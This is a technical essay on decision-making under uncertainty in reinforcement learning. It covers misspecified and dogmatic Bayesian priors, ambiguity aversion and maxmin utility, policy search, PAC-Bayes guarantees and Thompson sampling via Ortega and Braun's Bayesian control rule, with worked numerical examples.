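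The closest model was a flat line at zero, which also predicted Y with the lowest squared error. The prior gave it substantial weight. But as data accumulated, Bayesian updating moved towards increasingly complicated models, which predicted badly. When Grünwald and van Ommen changed the data so that the noise really was constant, Bayesian updating worked very well.

Their remedy is to learn more slowly, by raising the likelihood in Bayes' rule to a power between 0, which leaves the prior unchanged, and 1, which gives the standard rule. In one illustration, their method set the power to about 0.4 and the predictions became good again. They say that whether similar failures occur in real data needs further study, so the result shows that such failures can happen but doesn't estimate how often they do.

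Even a very broad prior can exclude the true environment. AIXI's prior includes every computable environment, but AIXI itself is not computable, so its prior would not include a world containing a second AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant argue that any agent that is part of its environment faces this problem, because it is smaller than the environment and so cannot hold a complete model of it, let alone of every alternative.

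### Priors that prevent learning

Realizability isn't enough either. For example, an agent might choose between two options at every step. The safe option always pays 0.5. The risky option pays either 1 forever or 0 forever, and in the bad case the agent can never go back to the safe one. The agent knows all this and assigns the bad case probability q.

The risky option is worth 1 − q per step on average, so the agent tries it only if q is below 0.5. Suppose q is 0.6 but the good case is the true one. The agent takes the safe option and receives 0.5, as it would in either case, so it learns nothing and q stays at 0.6. It therefore makes the same choice at every step, and after a million steps it has received half a million fewer units of reward than the risky option would have given.

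The prior is well specified, because it gives the truth a probability of 0.4. Hutter's second theorem doesn't apply, because no policy is self-optimizing for this pair of environments. Any policy that tries the risky option may get 0 forever, and one that never tries it may forgo 0.5 forever.

If the agent can go back, however, trying the risky option once loses it at most 0.5, so it should try whenever more than q/(1 − q) steps remain. Even with q = 0.9, ten steps are enough. But an agent that discounts each step by a factor of 0.9 behaves as if it had only ten steps left, however long it lives. If its q is above about 0.91, it never tries the risky option. This is why Hutter's long-run result for discounted rewards requires the agent to become increasingly patient, which excludes discounting by a constant factor.

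Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that a prior can keep an agent from abandoning almost any behaviour in this way. Their construction starts with any computable policy π, however foolish, and an ordinary broad prior over all computable environments. It then adds an environment that behaves exactly as the broad prior predicts while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. Leike and Hutter call this outcome "hell" and the resulting prior "dogmatic".

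Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the added environment has about ten times the weight of the broad prior. The agent then assigns a probability of 0.909 to ending up in hell if it deviates from π, so it expects a reward of at most 0.091 from deviating. It therefore follows π as long as it expects a reward above 0.1 from doing so. While it follows π, the added environment and the broad prior make identical predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights. The agent could discover its mistake only by deviating, which has lower expected utility under its prior.

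For example, π might predict a sequence of bits and get every third one right. An AIXI agent with the corresponding dogmatic prior would follow π and get a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get about half. With a different dogmatic prior, the agent would stay with any bandit arm that gives some reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, extends the construction to sets of environments that do not contain their own mixture.

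Leike and Hutter also showed that when the candidates include every computable environment, every policy is Pareto-optimal, because for any policy some environment rewards that policy's choices and punishes all others. Pareto optimality therefore cannot help choose between policies in this setting.

These priors are artificial, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural prior. Requiring the prior to be simple does not solve this, because simplicity depends on the programming language we use to measure it.

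One remedy is to explore more than the prior recommends, as Tor Lattimore's BayesExp algorithm does. In every computable environment, its average performance converges to the best that is still possible from wherever the agent has ended up. In the example with the two options, an agent that immediately tries the risky one meets this standard in both cases, since nothing better than 0 is available once it is trapped. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp must also take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Thompson sampling would eventually try the risky option too, though its performance also depends on its prior.

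An agent that gives a permanent disaster a probability of 0.6 has a good reason to avoid it, so it may be choosing correctly given its beliefs. But a probability chosen before the agent's first step can permanently determine its behaviour, even if nothing supports 0.6 over 0.4.

### Ellsberg's boxes

Some people think an agent with no grounds for choosing between probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 should not use a single number. Daniel Ellsberg gave the best-known example supporting this view in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961).

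Two boxes each hold 100 balls. Box A has 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Box B has red and black balls in an unknown proportion. You choose a box and a colour, draw one ball, and win $100 if it has that colour. Most people have no preference between the colours in either box. But many would rather draw from box A than from box B, whichever colour they are betting on.

No single prior fits both preferences. If an SEU agent prefers red from A to red from B, it must think the probability of red from B is below 0.5. If it also prefers black from A to black from B, it must think the probability of black from B is below 0.5. The two probabilities would then add up to less than 1. A dislike of risk doesn't explain the pattern, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing. An SEU agent that values the $100 picks the bet with the higher probability of winning, whatever its attitude to risk.

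In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that does fit. The agent has a set of priors instead of one. It calculates each option's expected utility under every prior and picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. If the agent thinks the probability of red from box B could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, a bet on either colour from B is worth 0.3 in the worst case, compared with 0.5 for a bet on either colour from A. Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms like Savage's, but with a weaker form of independence and an added preference for hedging.

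Under this rule, randomising can help. If you toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on from box B, your chance of winning is 0.5 whatever the box contains, so the coin toss is worth 0.5, while betting on either colour directly is worth only 0.3. The argument that a random policy never beats the best deterministic one relied on averaging under a single prior, and it fails when the agent considers the worst of several priors.

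### What many priors cost

Maxmin agents explore less because they are pessimistic. If q in the two-option example could be anything from 0.1 to 0.6, the risky option is worth 0.4 in the worst case, so a maxmin agent never tries it. An SEU agent that took the midpoint, 0.35, would try it. Maxmin also gives absurd answers if the set of priors is unrestricted. As Kleine Buening and colleagues note, the worst prior is then one under which every reward is zero, and all policies are equally good.

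They therefore minimise regret, which is the difference between what the agent gets and what it could have got if it had known the true environment. For the two options, the rewards and regrets per step are as follows:

| Policy | Reward, good case | Reward, bad case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the safe option | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Try the risky option | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Toss a fair coin, then commit to one of the two | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

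The coin toss halves the largest regret. In the minimax-Bayes setting, the agent plays against an opponent who picks the prior without seeing the agent's policy. The opponent's best choice is q = 0.5, which leaves an SEU agent indifferent between the two deterministic policies, and the agent's best reply is to mix them. Kleine Buening and colleagues found the same structure in a test with two candidate MDPs. The minimax policy mixed two policies that were both optimal under the worst-case prior, and its regret was the same in both MDPs.

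They also tested the approach on larger problems. In sets of 16 MDPs, the minimax policy had a significantly lower worst-case regret than the policy that was optimal under a uniform prior. Minimax policies are designed to achieve this, so a more informative test used MDPs with 5 states, 2 actions and a horizon of 1,000, where they could only approximate the minimax policy. They compared three policies under six priors, and the approximate minimax policy was the most robust overall, but they had no guarantee that it would be robust to other priors. All these results also depend on the set of environments, which someone still has to choose, and there is no guarantee if the true environment lies outside it.

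Information can also lower the value that an agent with several priors places on a bet, whatever the information turns out to be. Suppose you are a maxmin agent holding a bet on heads, and a friend tosses a fair coin and draws a ball from box B. You value the bet at 0.5. The friend then tells you only whether the two results "match", meaning heads with red or tails with black. If they match, the probability of heads is now equal to the proportion of red balls in the box, which could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. If they don't, it is equal to the proportion of black balls, which has the same range. Either way, you now value the bet at only 0.3, so you would pay to avoid hearing the answer.

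This is a problem for an agent that acts repeatedly, because it may no longer want to follow the plan that looked best at the start. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that the problem disappears if the set of priors satisfies a condition called rectangularity. Satisfying this condition can require adding priors that the agent had no other reason to include, which may make the agent even more cautious.

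An SEU agent never pays to avoid free information of this kind, which is a large part of the case for keeping a single prior. Howard Raiffa added to that case in his 1961 reply to Ellsberg, arguing that nobody has a reason to pay extra for box A, because tossing a coin to decide which way to bet on box B makes it an even bet.

A single prior can also represent more ignorance than it seems to. An agent that considers every mixture of colours in box B equally likely gives red a probability of 0.5 for both boxes. If it draws a red ball from a box and puts it back, the probability of drawing red from that box again stays at 0.5 for box A but rises to about 0.67 for box B. The two boxes are equally good for one bet, but the SEU agent prefers box B for a series of bets because it can learn about that box's mixture from the draws.

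These are good arguments against a maxmin agent's choices, but they don't supply a prior for 360 transition probabilities or help an agent whose prior leaves out the truth. Using many priors also doesn't reduce the work before the first action. One of Kleine Buening and colleagues' methods repeatedly picks a prior, solves the original planning problem to find the Bayes-optimal policy for that prior, and uses the result to discard part of the remaining range of priors. They used a horizon of five steps to keep the calculations exact.

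## Policy search that returns a distribution over policies

In Ortega and Braun's alternative, a policy search method uses the agent's predictive model and utility function to look for a close-to-optimal policy in a set of candidates, Π. In the most general case, it returns a probability distribution B(π) over the candidates, which represents the agent's uncertainty about which candidate is optimal. If the search solves the SEU problem, B(π) gives positive probability only to optimal policies, but otherwise some uncertainty remains.

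The coin game with two tosses has eight deterministic policies. Suppose the agent has only had time to compare the two possible first guesses, so it knows that the best policy starts with heads but not how it continues. It might then give a probability of 1/4 to each of the four policies that start with heads. Following one of these at random is worth 1.05. A finished search would put all its probability on the best policy, "heads, then whatever came up first", which is worth 1.30.

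Many methods return only a single best guess, a special case in which all the probability lies on one candidate. Ortega and Braun object that an agent overfits its experience if it treats this guess as certain. For example, a doctor who has seen one recovery with drug A and one failure with drug B overfits by prescribing only A from then on. An agent that stays too uncertain, however, underuses what it has learned.

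### Credences, lotteries and proposals

Ortega and Braun describe B(π) as a credence, the probability that policy π is optimal, and derive it from the agent's beliefs about its environment. A distribution over policies can also be a lottery, from which the agent draws the policy it will follow, or a proposal, which a search method uses to pick the next candidates to test.

These can be three different distributions even in a simple problem. Suppose an agent knows that one of two plans, A and B, is worth 1 and the other 0, but it hasn't finished calculating which and considers both equally likely. It also knows that plan C is worth 0.8. Its credence that a plan is optimal is 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. If it has to act now, it should choose C with probability 1, because A and B are each worth only 0.5 on average. If it has time to test one plan first, it should test A or B, since either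 test reveals which of them is worth 1.

The standard SEU objection to the lottery is that drawing a policy at random never beats following the best candidate. An agent that doesn't know which candidate is best still gains nothing by randomising if it can put an average value on each one, given its uncertainty about the calculation. In the example, the agent doesn't know which plan is best, but it does better by choosing C than by drawing at random.

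A lottery therefore needs some further justification. The agent may be unable to compute even the averages. In the game with the secret clause, random settings earn 7/8 of the maximum without any search. The agent may also expect to act many times and learn by varying its choices. Or it may want a guarantee that holds without a trusted prior. The best-developed theory of distributions over policies comes from the pursuit of such guarantees.

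### Searching a smaller class

There are too many deterministic policies to compare one by one, so practical methods search a much smaller class. *Policy Search via Density Estimation* (Ng, Parr and Koller, 1999) describes each candidate policy by a list of numbers, w. For example, if there are two actions and the state x is a single number, the policy might take the first action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w₁ − w₂x)). Each policy in this class is then specified by only two numbers, whatever the horizon.

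Gradient ascent starts from some w and estimates how the expected utility would change if each number in w were slightly larger. It then moves w in the direction of steepest improvement, and repeats both steps until no small change helps. In the coin game with one toss, the agent might guess heads with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). Its expected utility is 0.45 + 0.10p, and the slope with respect to w is 0.10 × p(1 − p). The slope is always positive, so w keeps rising and p approaches 1. In other problems, gradient ascent may stop at a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves although a very different one would be better.

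The result is a single w. The policy it describes may choose actions at random, but B(π) puts all its probability on that one policy.

Ng and colleagues tested their method on a simulated bicycle, where the task was to ride to a goal 1 km away. The policies chose among nine actions using 12 hand-picked features of the state, so each policy was a list of 108 numbers. The method found policies with a median riding distance under 1.1 km. Earlier work with the same simulator had reported distances of about 7 km, and about 1.7 km in its best trial. The comparison is not quite fair, because the earlier method learned from experience instead of planning with a simulator. The result also depended somewhat on the settings, and the best runs used a starting distribution of states fitted partly to data from earlier, less successful trials.

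This approach needs only one model of how the environment works, or a simulator that returns a sample next state for any state and action, rather than a prior over every possible environment. If the simulator is wrong, the search will find a policy that suits the wrong environment. Some methods track uncertainty during the search. *Bayesian Policy Reuse* (2015) describes one, by Engel and Ghavamzadeh, that estimates the slope from completed runs and keeps a probability distribution over it. This distribution represents uncertainty about which way to adjust the policy, not about which policy is optimal.

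The earlier result that randomising never helps relies on policies that can depend on the whole history, so it can fail when the policy class is restricted. Consider a robot with no memory in a hallway, where the goal is in the middle and all the middle cells look alike. If the robot always moves right from those cells, it reaches the goal from the left half but never from the right half. If it picks a direction at random at every step, it eventually reaches the goal from either half. Randomising once is not enough, because a robot that draws "always right" or "always left" and sticks to it fails from one side.

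Among policies without memory that stay the same at every time step, the best random policy can be better than the best deterministic one by an arbitrarily large amount. But Bagnell, Kakade and colleagues (2003) showed in *Policy search by dynamic programming* that if the policy may change from one time step to the next, some deterministic policy is at least as good as any random one. In the hallway, the robot can go right for long enough to clear the left half, and then go left. A fixed random policy takes time that grows at least as fast as the square of the hallway's length.

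Finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, even approximately, so restricting the search to a smaller class of policies is not enough to make it easy. Bagnell and colleagues' algorithm avoids this difficulty by asking the user for a baseline distribution, which indicates roughly how often a good policy would visit each state at each time step. The algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step, it picks the rule with the highest expected future reward, assuming that the state is drawn from the baseline distribution and that the rules already chosen for later steps will be followed. It therefore needs only one rule per time step, not a decision for every history, and it runs in polynomial time.

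If the average reward per step lies between 0 and 1, the resulting policy falls short of any other policy in the class by at most T × (ε + d). Here ε is the largest error in choosing a rule, and d measures how far the baseline is from the states the other policy visits. With T = 10, ε = 0.005 and d = 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.15. With T = 100, the same errors give a bound of 1.5, which guarantees nothing because the shortfall can't exceed 1 anyway.

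In small problems, even a crude hint about where a good policy goes can be enough to find one. Bagnell and colleagues gave the algorithm a baseline that treated all states as equally likely, then added up the steps its policy took to reach the goal from every starting cell. In a hallway maze, the total was 21, compared with 18 for the best policy with unlimited memory. In a harder maze, it was 55, which fell to 48 when they reran the algorithm with baselines based on its own earlier policies. The best policy with unlimited memory took 39. No deterministic policy without memory or a clock could reach the goal from every cell in either maze.

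### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method keeps a distribution over candidates throughout the search. Reuven Rubinstein developed it from a technique for estimating the probabilities of rare events, and a good policy in a large class is a rare event of a kind. *Follow the Winners* (2026), which adapts the method to deep reinforcement learning, sets out the usual steps:

1. Draw a batch of candidates from the current distribution.
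2. Score each one, for example by its average reward over some sample runs.
3. Keep a fixed fraction with the highest scores, the "elite".
4. Refit the distribution to make the elite candidates as probable as possible, and start again.

*Cross-Entropy Method Variants for Optimization* (2020) gives the formulas for refitting a normal distribution. The new mean is the average of the elite candidates, and the new variance is their average squared distance from that mean. A typical choice is to keep the best 10 of 100 candidates.

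Suppose candidates differ only in a number x, and get steadily worse as x moves away from 3 in either direction. If the distribution is already centred at 3, the best 10% of a large batch lie within about 0.13 standard deviations of 3. Refitting the distribution to them shrinks its standard deviation to about 7% of its previous value. After three rounds, it is about 0.04% of the original.

The distribution narrows even when the method has learned nothing, so a narrow distribution does not imply near-certainty about the best policy. Suppose all candidates are equally good and their scores differ only by luck. The elite is then a random selection. With 10 elite candidates, the variance formula removes a tenth of the variance per round on average, so after 50 rounds only about 0.5% is left and the distribution has settled on an arbitrary candidate. It is a proposal distribution, and its width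 depends on the number of rounds and the size of the elite as well as on the information in the scores.

Users of the cross-entropy method end up with a single solution rather than a distribution. The algorithm in *Sample-Efficient and Smooth Cross-Entropy Method Model Predictive Control Using Deterministic Samples* (2025) returns the best candidate from the final elite, and the paper notes that some variants return the final mean instead. According to *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning* (2020), the solution may be only a local optimum, and the method can be slow because of the number of candidates it has to score.

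In *Low-complexity modular policies*, the candidates are Pac-Man policies built from simple rules. The paper contrasts the cross-entropy method with random guessing, which draws every candidate from the same fixed distribution and keeps the best. If one candidate in a million is good, random guessing needs about a million draws to find one. The cross-entropy method can need far fewer, but only if good candidates resemble each other, so that finding moderately good ones helps it find better ones. Refitting the distribution doesn't help in Ortega and colleagues' heap of straws, because good candidates there don't resemble each other in this way.

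The search can also permanently exclude some policies. If each rule has its own probability of being part of the policy, refitting sets that probability to the share of elite candidates that contain the rule. If no elite candidate contains a rule, its probability drops to zero and the search never proposes it again, unless the programmer limits how much one update can change the probability. This has the same effect as giving an environment a prior probability of zero, except that here one unlucky batch can cause it.

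The cross-entropy method requires neither a gradient nor a prior over environments, and the sample runs can come from a simulator or from the real environment. Real runs don't depend on the agent's model being right, but the agent suffers the consequences of every bad policy it tests.

### A prior over policies

Wingate, Goodman and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Policy Search with Policy Priors*, put the prior on policies instead of environments. Their prior p(π) expresses what a good policy probably looks like, for example that a good route through a maze tends to head in one main direction. The target of the search is a distribution that combines this prior with each policy's value V(π), its expected total reward:

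Q(π) ∝ p(π) × e^V(π)

There are usually too many policies to calculate Q directly, so the algorithm samples from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo. It starts with a policy drawn from the prior and proposes a random change, such as a different action in one state. It estimates the new policy's value from sample runs, then accepts or rejects the change. If the old and new policies are equally probable under the prior, and the reverse change is equally likely to be proposed, the algorithm accepts every improvement, a loss of 1 with probability e^(−1), or 37%, and a loss of 5 with probability below 1%. It can leave a local optimum because it sometimes accepts losses.

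In the long run, the algorithm visits each policy in proportion to Q. If two policies have equal priors and are worth 3 and 2, it visits them in a ratio of about 73 to 27. These proportions are not based on any observation, although they look like Bayesian credences. Wingate and colleagues derive the formula from Bayes' rule by introducing an artificial event whose probability they define as proportional to e^V(π). Multiplying all the rewards by 10 changes the ratio to about 22,000 to 1, even though the agent has learned nothing and both scales represent the same preferences in SEU theory. The choice of scale needs some other justification, and one exists if search itself uses resources.

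The number of policies matters too. If one policy is worth 10 and a million others are worth 0, all with equal priors, the algorithm spends only about 2% of its time at the good one. This matters less than it seems to, because Wingate and colleagues use Q too as a proposal. When the search ends, they take the highest-value policy it visited instead of drawing one from Q.

They tested the effect of the prior in a simple maze, with about 5,000 policy evaluations per search. A prior that favoured moving north, the right general direction, found good policies faster than a neutral one, while a prior that favoured moving south was "disastrous". In another version, the algorithm started with a neutral prior and learned the bias during the search. If moving north worked in one part of the maze, it proposed north more often elsewhere. This did almost as well as the prior that favoured north from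 the start.

A second maze gave a reward for progress only in the first half. Searches that changed one step at a time kept stopping where the reward ended. Searches whose prior allowed reusable sequences, such as several steps north followed by some steps west, learned useful sequences in the first half and reliably reached the goal. When the reward for progress covered the whole maze, the same sequences made the search slightly worse. The benefit of a prior over policies therefore depends on the problem, as does the benefit of a prior over environments.

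Still, a wrong prior here delays the discovery of a good policy but does not rule it out, because Wingate and colleagues give every candidate a positive prior probability. The sample runs also measure each policy's value regardless of the prior. But an agent with limited time may not find a good policy before time runs out, as the southward bias shows.

In *Bayesian Policy Search for Stochastic Domains*, Tolpin, Zhou and Yang (2020) point out that this earlier work covers only partially observable problems with deterministic actions and policies, and fixed initial and final states. The method is harder to apply when rewards depend on chance. Suppose one policy gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, while another always gives 2. The second has the higher expected reward, 2 against 1. But if the search weights each run by e^reward, it favours the gamble, whose average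 weight is about 2,200, compared with 7.4 for the safe policy. To avoid this, the search has to average each policy's reward over chance before taking the exponential. For problems of this kind, Tolpin and colleagues propose nested inference, in which one inference problem sits inside another.

### Guarantees without a correct prior

All these methods choose policies by their scores on sample runs, and the winner's score usually overstates its true performance. Suppose 100 candidates each succeed half the time, and the agent tests each one on 100 runs. The best of them will appear to succeed about 62% of the time. This overestimate grows as the search compares more candidates.

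PAC-Bayes theory, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", limits how misleading the sample can be. Suppose each policy's loss in an environment lies between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a crash and 0 for none. The agent chooses a starting distribution P₀ over policies, then sees n sample environments and chooses a final distribution P. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample,

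true loss of P ≤ average sample loss of P + √[ (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ]

KL(P‖P₀) is the KL divergence of the final distribution P from the starting distribution P₀, and both losses are averages over policies drawn from P. With n = 1,000, δ = 0.01 and a KL divergence of 5, the margin is about 0.083. If the sample loss is 0.10, the agent can be 99% confident that the true loss is at most 0.183. The bound holds for every P at once, so the agent can choose P after looking at the data.

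Much of the margin comes from the sample size alone. If the agent keeps P₀ unchanged, the KL divergence is 0 and the margin is still 0.066. Searching a large set adds little to the margin. If P₀ is uniform over a million candidates and P puts all its probability on one of them, the KL divergence is ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, and the margin is about 0.106.

The bound holds even if P₀ is inaccurate. A Bayesian prior that gives the truth a tiny probability can mislead the agent for a long time, but a badly chosen P₀ only weakens the bound. If P₀ gives the chosen policy a probability of 10^(−100), the margin rises to 0.35. If it gives that policy zero probability, the bound is infinite and therefore useless.

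The bound does require the agent to choose P₀ before seeing the data, since otherwise it could set P₀ equal to P and avoid any penalty for its search. It also requires the sample environments to be independent draws from the same distribution as the environments the policy will face. The theory thus replaces a prior over environments with a sample of them. A sample is much easier to obtain than a prior if the agent's designer can collect examples, but impossible to obtain if the agent will only ever meet one environment of its kind.

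### What the guarantees look like in practice

Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018) applied the theory to robots in *PAC-Bayes Control*. Their method needs only example environments and a way to compute any policy's loss in each one, usually a simulator. They decided against modelling the unknown surroundings as a POMDP because nobody can write down a realistic distribution over all the environments a robot might meet.

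In their first test, a simulated vehicle with a depth sensor drove for 100 time steps among 20 to 40 cylindrical obstacles. The loss was 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. They chose 50 steering policies, started from a uniform distribution over them, and minimised the PAC-Bayes bound with δ = 0.01. They checked the result by estimating the true collision rate from 100,000 new environments.

| Training environments | Guaranteed collision rate, at most | Estimated true rate |
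|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.178 | 0.087 |
| 500 | 0.135 | 0.084 |
| 1,000 | 0.121 | 0.088 |
| 10,000 | 0.096 | 0.083 |

The vehicle drove about as well after 100 environments as after 10,000. The extra data mainly raised the success rate its designers could prove. In a second version, each policy had ten continuously adjustable numbers. With 100 environments, this version's true success rate was slightly higher than the first's (92.5% versus 91.3%), but its guaranteed rate was lower (77.6% versus 82.2%).

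The distribution in these tests is a lottery, because the guarantee concerns the average loss of a policy drawn from it. If Majumdar and colleagues had minimised only the average loss on the sample, a single policy would have been enough, as under SEU, because the average is linear in the probabilities. The KL term is not linear, so it can be worth spreading the probability over several policies. With continuously adjustable policies and a normal P₀, some spread is necessary, because putting all the probability on one policy makes the KL divergence from P₀ infinite. The lottery improves the guarantee, but its average loss in future environments cannot be lower than that of the best single policy.

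Majumdar and colleagues also tested the method on a real drone. From 1,000 simulated environments, they derived a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%, and the drone succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. This result is consistent with the guarantee, but 20 trials are too few to confirm it, and the theorem doesn't cover differences between the simulator and the real world.

They extended the theorem to cases where the new environments come from a different distribution, if its KL divergence from the old one is below a known limit. With a limit of 0.0819 and 5,000 training environments, the vehicle had a guaranteed success rate of 80.3% and an estimated true rate of 91.8%. They could calculate the limit in this test because they had designed both distributions. A user who doesn't know the new distribution has to guess the limit, which again requires a judgment about unseen environments.

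Learning inside one environment raises another difficulty, because the steps of a run depend on each other. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2025) derived a bound that accounts for this dependence in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*. It uses the mixing time, which is the number of steps after which the state hardly depends on where the run began. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99 per step, and the agent has 1,000 long runs, a KL divergence of 5 and δ = 0.01. The total discounted reward is then at most 100, and the margin is about 0.7 if the mixing time is 1 step, 7 if it is 100 and 22 if it is 1,000. If a run can get stuck permanently in either of two places, the mixing time is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply.

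Zitouni and colleagues built the bound into a learning algorithm, PB-SAC, which keeps a normal distribution over the weights of a neural network. On four simulated walking and running tasks, it performed about as well as the standard algorithm it extends, and its certified reward rose during training. To explore, PB-SAC draws several policies from the distribution and follows the one with the highest estimated value. The distribution therefore also serves as a proposal, although the certificate covers only the average over draws.

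The certificates deserve some caution for two reasons. First, PB-SAC has to estimate the mixing time from the data, and an estimate that is too low makes the certificate overconfident. Zitouni and colleagues therefore take the highest of several estimates, which is sensible but doesn't guarantee that the estimate is high enough. Second, PB-SAC repeatedly moves its starting distribution towards the current one to keep the KL divergence small. This respects the condition on P₀ only if the runs used for each certificate did not influence the starting distribution. The algorithm does collect fresh runs for each update.

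A cleaner way to get a good starting distribution is to split the data, using one part to choose P₀ and the rest to calculate the bound. With 1,000 samples and a KL divergence of 50, the margin is 0.171. If choosing P₀ on half the data cuts the divergence to 5, the margin on the other 500 samples is 0.116. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues, 2025) repeats this over up to six parts, using the result from each part as the starting distribution for the next.

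They trained policies on five simulated movement tasks, froze each policy, and ran it for 100 episodes to calculate a bound with δ = 0.025 and another 100 to test the bound. For well-trained policies, the correlation between the bound and the test error was above 0.9 in almost all tasks. For the least-trained policies on the hardest task to predict, the correlation rose from 0.4 with the simplest bound to 0.65 when the data was split into six parts. In one task, this split gave bounds about as tight as the simpler methods gave with twice as much data. However, the distribution here is over networks that predict the reward of one fixed policy that an earlier search chose. The bound indicates how far to trust that prediction.

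A PAC-Bayes bound also doesn't measure how far a policy is from the optimum. The vehicle's guaranteed collision rate of at most 17.8% would hold even if some policy outside the 50 candidates never crashed. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policy certificates, which limit this gap. After each episode, the algorithm calculates a number that, with high probability, is at least the difference between the best policy's value and the current one's. A user can wait until this number is small enough before using the policy. Christoph Dann and colleagues showed how to compute such certificates efficiently, but for MDPs small enough to list every state. In those MDPs, finding the optimal policy is already easy once the agent knows the probabilities.

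## Sampling a policy from beliefs about the environment

Planning for an unknown environment can be far harder than planning for any one of the possible environments. So at each step, Ortega and Braun's agent draws one possible environment at random, according to its current beliefs, and takes the action that would be best if that environment were the true one. Researchers call this Thompson sampling, after William Thompson, who proposed an early version in 1933.

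Thompson wanted to find out which of two drugs was better while giving the worse one to as few patients as possible. He suggested that if drug A has probability P of being the better drug, given the evidence so far, then a share P of the next patients should get A and the rest should get B.

Suppose a doctor initially considers every recovery rate equally likely for both drugs, then sees one recovery with A and one failure with B. The probability that A is better is now 5/6, so the next patient has a one in six chance of getting B. After 8 recoveries in 10 patients with A and 4 in 10 with B, the probability that A is better is about 0.96, and the chance of getting B falls to about 4%. The doctor never permanently abandons a drug because of a few unlucky results, but gives the drug that looks worse to fewer patients as the evidence against it grows.

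To do this without calculating P, the doctor can draw a possible recovery rate for each drug from current beliefs and prescribe the drug with the higher draw. The probability that A has the higher draw is P.

Matching choices to probabilities is a mistake if the probabilities are already known. If a light is red 70% of the time and green otherwise, someone who always predicts red is right 70% of the time, while someone who predicts red on a random 70% of occasions is right only 58% of the time. People and animals in experiments still tend to do something like the second. Thompson's doctor has a better reason to vary the choice, because each prescription also provides evidence about the drug.

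### From environments to policies

Ortega and Braun extend the idea from drugs to whole policies. They assume that the agent knows an optimal policy for each possible environment θ, and write b for the map from environments to policies, so that π = b(θ). The agent's beliefs about its environment then determine how probable it is that each policy is optimal:

B(π) = sum of P(θ) over all environments θ with b(θ) = π

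In the coin game, the best policy is to guess heads if the coin's probability of heads is 0.9 and tails if it is 0.2. The agent thinks the two coins are equally likely, so each policy has a probability of 0.5 of being best. If the agent also considered a coin whose probability of heads is 0.6, and thought all three equally likely, "guess heads" would have a probability of 2/3 of being best. An agent that had ruled out the 0.2 coin would know to guess heads even if it couldn't tell the other two apart, so finding the best policy can take less evidence than identifying the environment.

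Here, a policy is "optimal" if someone who knew the true environment would choose it, and B(π) is the probability that π is optimal in this sense. With two tosses, the policy "heads, then whatever came up first" has the highest SEU, but its probability under B is zero because it is not the best policy for either coin.

To act, the agent repeats four steps:

1. Draw an environment θ from current beliefs.
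2. Take the action that b(θ) prescribes after the history so far.
3. Observe the result.
4. Update the probability of every environment by Bayes' rule.

The policies in the map do not have to come from maximising expected utility. Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, require only that each policy produces the behaviour the designer wants in its environment, such as staying close to a planned path. A designer could therefore use this method to combine controllers built separately for different conditions.

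### Why an agent's own actions are not evidence

The update in step 4 can easily go wrong. Suppose environment 1 calls for action A, environment 2 calls for action B, and the agent thinks them equally likely. It happens to draw environment 1, so it takes action A. If it now applies Bayes' rule to its own action, the probability of environment 1 becomes

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

The agent is certain that it is in environment 1 before it has observed anything. If it had drawn environment 2, it would have been just as certain that it was in environment 2.

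The agent took action A because of a random draw that didn't depend on which environment was true, so taking it is not evidence about the environment. The calculation would be right if someone who knew the environment had taken action A, because their choice would show conclusively which environment was true.

Ortega and Braun's remedy is to treat the agent's own actions as interventions, a concept from the theory of causality developed by Judea Pearl and others. An intervention sets a variable from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it. The variable's value is then no evidence about its usual causes, although it still influences the variable's effects. Setting an action to a is written do(a). In the example, the probability of do(A) is 1 in both environments, so it cancels out of Bayes' rule and the agent's beliefs stay at 0.5 each.

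The general rule follows from the same step. The agent's full model is a product of three kinds of factor: the prior P(θ), the probability P(aₖ | θ, hₖ₋₁) that the policy for θ gives to each action, and the probability P(oₖ | θ, hₖ₋₁, aₖ) of each observation. Treating past actions as interventions replaces every past action's factor with 1, which leaves

P(θ | do(a₁…aₜ₋₁), o₁…oₜ₋₁) ∝ P(θ) × ∏ₖ P(oₖ | θ, hₖ₋₁, aₖ), for k from 1 to t − 1

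Writing w(θ) for this updated probability, the agent takes its next action with probability

P(aₜ | do(a₁…aₜ₋₁), o₁…oₜ₋₁) = Σ_θ w(θ) × P(aₜ | θ, hₜ₋₁)

Ortega and Braun call this the Bayesian control rule. Drawing one θ with probability w(θ) and following its policy gives every action exactly this probability, so the agent never has to calculate the sum. The rule is therefore a general form of Thompson sampling.

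Past actions still matter, because the probability of each observation depends on the action before it. Ortega and Braun compare the agent to a statistician who fits a model to one data point and uses it to simulate a second. She learns nothing from the simulated point itself, but if she feeds it into a process that returns a third point, she can learn from the response.

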